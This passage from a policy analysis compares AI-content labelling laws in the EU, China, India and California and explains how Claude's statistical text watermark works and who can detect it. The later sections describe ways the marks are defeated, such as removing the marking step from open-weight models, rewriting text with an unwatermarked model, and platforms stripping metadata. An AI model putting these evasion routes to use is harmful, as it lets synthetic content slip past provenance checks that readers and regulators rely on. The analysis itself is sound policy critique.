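#### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of the 266, 103 signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. The law still binds them, but they have to show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

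Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies, but regulators can still find that it broke the law. The European Parliament and Council state that codes of this kind do not grant the "presumption of compliance" that PPC Land wrote signatories would get.

Google signed, but warned that people will find it harder to get the context they need if overlapping AI labels and legal notices flood the web. Google has an interest in lighter rules, but the experiments on labels give its warning some support.

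### China, India and California

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, require AI services to label content in two ways. The first is a label people can see or hear, such as words on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. The second is a metadata entry that marks the content as AI-generated and identifies the service. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Users can ask for a file without the visible or audible label, but the service must first explain the user's duties and then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

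Chinese platforms must check the metadata of what people upload and attach one of three notices:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell readers |
|---|---|
| Metadata saying that AI made the content | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader says AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

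The label wording in the measures sensibly shows readers how strong the evidence is. Western platforms tend to use the same words for a signed record and a detector's estimate. Uploaders must declare AI content, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. The measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws.

India amended its rules for internet companies in February 2026. A service that lets people create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if it is synthetic. The government dropped its first draft's requirement that the label cover at least 10% of a picture.

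A platform that knowingly ignores the Indian rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post, which could be worse for a large social network than a fine. This risk gives platforms a reason to label doubtful content as synthetic, since wrongly labelling a genuine photograph carries no comparable penalty.

California passed its law, SB 942, in 2024. A second law, AB 853, postponed SB 942's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. The rules now in force require makers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden record in images, audio and video, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detector. The law doesn't require marks on text.

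From 1 January 2027, the additions in AB 853 require social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must tell users when the data shows that a camera captured the content or that AI made or substantially altered it, and let them inspect the data. As far as is technically feasible, they must not knowingly remove the data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option, on by default, to record the device and time in pictures. Apple's Reference Image would probably not comply, because photographers have to switch it on.

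California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that committed one violation a day for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large platform.

### Which laws bind the platforms

| Party | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI generator | Machine-readable mark | Visible label and metadata | Visible label, and metadata where feasible | Hidden record and optional visible label, but not for text |
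| Camera maker | No duty | No duty | No duty | Record of device and time, from 2028 |
| Platform | Encouraged to keep marks | Must check for marks and display a notice | Large social networks must ask, check and label | Must read, keep and show provenance data, from 2027 |
| Uploader | Professional users must disclose deepfakes and some text | Must declare AI content | Must declare it on large social networks | No duty |

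Only California will directly forbid platforms from stripping provenance data, which nearly every large network did in the upload tests. China comes close by requiring platforms to read the metadata, show a notice, and add their own entry to the file. India requires large networks to display a label, but its explicit ban on removing marks is aimed at services that create synthetic content.

The EU regulates AI in more detail than the other jurisdictions, but it lets platforms choose whether to preserve marks. Bontcheva and colleagues write that platforms are "encouraged" to do so, and they define "encouraged" as purely voluntary. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and mentions deepfake labels as one possible method. The Commission could use that law to press a platform to preserve marks, but the platform could argue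 that it had dealt with the risk in another way.

California's law is also the only one that helps people show that a photograph is real. The EU's AI Act covers only content that AI has made or changed, so it doesn't stop a network from deleting the signature from a real photograph.

### The marking of Claude's text

Text is the hardest kind of content to mark. Europe's rule drew the most attention when it began to apply to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new models would watermark the text they write and attach Content Credentials to the files they make. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

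A language model writes one token at a time and often has several good candidates for the next one. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" may be equally likely. The model normally chooses between them at random, but with the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words.

A simplified version with one round per word shows how this leaves a trace. Here the model chooses between two equally likely words. The key gives each word a value of 0 or 1, as unpredictably as a coin toss. The model draws twice and keeps the word with the higher value. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and that word has the value 1 in half of those cases. Otherwise it draws both words, and at least one has the value 1 in three-quarters of those cases. The chosen word therefore has the value 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in text written without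 the key.

Nobody could spot this in a single sentence. Over 16 such choices, unmarked text scores 8 on average and marked text scores 10, but chance alone typically moves the score by 2. Over 400 choices, the averages are 200 and 250, while chance moves the score by only about 10, so someone with the key can tell the two apart with great confidence.

By the same arithmetic, the watermark fails when only one word is right. In the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, for example, both draws produce the same word, so the key makes no difference. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the watermark than an essay does.

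#### Who can check

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a free public tool that reads the credentials in files. The text detector is in private preview, open to applications from regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, civil-society groups and some businesses that have to check their own output, so an ordinary reader cannot check whether Claude wrote a product review.

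The code allows this restriction because text detection is less reliable and the public might misread a doubtful result. The precaution is reasonable, but it means the people the law is supposed to inform have to rely on someone else to run the check and tell them the result.

#### Stigma and false inference

The main objection is that people will take the mark as proof that a machine wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who write a release themselves and use Claude to clean up, translate or format it. The release could carry an AI signature even though all the ideas came from a person.

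Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If a press officer asks only for grammar corrections, Claude will probably change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. The company concedes the point about translation, where Claude chooses every word. It also says that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

The reply therefore works for proofreading but not for translation. If a Portuguese scientist writes a paper in her own language and has Claude translate it into English, the text will be strongly marked, and so will an essay that Claude invents from a student's one-line request. A school with access to the detector would get the same kind of result for both, and would need another way to find out who did the thinking.

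Schools and employers already use software that guesses from style whether AI wrote something. A watermark check gives better evidence because it looks for a pattern deliberately added to Claude's text. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* rightly distinguishes provenance from proof in its title. Anthropic also warns that the two are different, but a teacher who sees only a positive result may never read that warning.

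Anthropic also says that the mark contains nothing about the user, which avoids some of the privacy problems of richer provenance records.

#### Quality and reach

Critics also argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words. In the simplified version above, the watermark doesn't change how often each word appears, averaged over all possible keys. Google DeepMind also served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports Bontcheva's view that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is one reason for the 200-token threshold.

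The AI researcher Raschka also asked why a European rule should mark text for everyone, since Anthropic could apply the watermark only to users in the EU. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit marking by region. And if a company marked only European users' output, unmarked text from users elsewhere would still reach European readers. As a result, American users get a text watermark that no American law in this comparison requires.

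### What compulsion cannot reach

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The software that chooses the words or finishes the picture usually adds the watermark, so whoever runs that software can remove the step. The first draft of the code proposed building marks into open-weight models during training (Cooley, *EU AI Act*, 2025). WITNESS (2026) urged the drafters to keep this measure, but they dropped it, and the final code only encourages marking in the model itself.

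The drafters had some reason for this concession, because a mark learned in training may not survive if the person who downloads the model trains it further. But it is a large concession, since the makers of open models only have to tell users in the documentation that they shouldn't remove marks. In California, from 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required record. This could make unmarked generators harder to find, though it won't affect copies that people already have.

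The EU's AI Act legally applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output, but fines mainly deter companies with customers and bank accounts in Europe. They do little to deter anonymous developers or fraud gangs using modified tools. These are also the people most likely to make harmful fakes, so a law can get nearly every well-known generator to mark its output and still miss much of the content that worries lawmakers.

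Edited text is another gap. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark but a complete rewrite will. Raschka notes that someone could use a second, unwatermarked model to rewrite the text, although this might make it worse, because they would have to change many words without knowing which ones carry the mark. A student might accept worse text, and a spammer certainly would.

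Chinese and Indian law try to fill these gaps by asking uploaders whether their content is AI-generated. But the TikTok data suggest that disclosure can shrink honest creators' audiences, so these rules can reward false declarations, as P3P did. India's requirement that platforms check the answers is therefore important, but detectors have little evidence to use when a file has no mark.

Everyone involved can also comply with the AI Act while readers see no label. For example, a generator marks a picture, the uploader has no duty to disclose it because the use is personal, and a social network strips the metadata. The watermark may still be in the picture, but somebody has to suspect the picture and know which company's detector to try. IPTC says that until the detectors work together, fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each company's system in turn.

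Under the exception for edited text, a website could similarly publish dozens of AI-written political articles a day without a label if an editor reviewed each one and took responsibility for it. Under the code, organisations that aren't established media should name that editor and publish contact details, which gives readers someone to complain to but doesn't make the articles more accurate.

### Compliance and enforcement so far

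The EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so there has been almost no time to measure compliance. Anthropic's own list is one early indication of what a large provider has done. By early December, 19 Claude models supported text watermarks, including some released well before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how much the model's word choices vary. The list shows what Anthropic has switched on, but outsiders would need broad access to the detector to test how well the watermarks work.

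The detector arrived after the marking. PPC Land noted in August that Anthropic had announced its marks without releasing a public tool to detect them or giving a date for one, although the code requires free detection. The private preview has since met part of that requirement.

The number of signatories says less about compliance. Most of ICRA's backers broke a similar promise, although they didn't face fines.

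China has required labels on AI content for 15 months. WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu all announced labelling rules or tools around the time the requirement took effect, so large platforms responded quickly to the law. In February 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content.

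These figures show that the authorities enforce the rules against individual users, which is more than the FTC did with P3P. They don't show how many AI posts carry a label, because the regulator gave no total to compare them with. Penalties could have risen because more people were breaking the rules or because officials were checking more closely. Some of the accounts had also posted fake news or impersonated real people, which Chinese authorities could have punished without a labelling law. An audit of Douyin and WeChat like the ones Indicator ran on Western platforms would give a clearer measure of how many AI posts are labelled.
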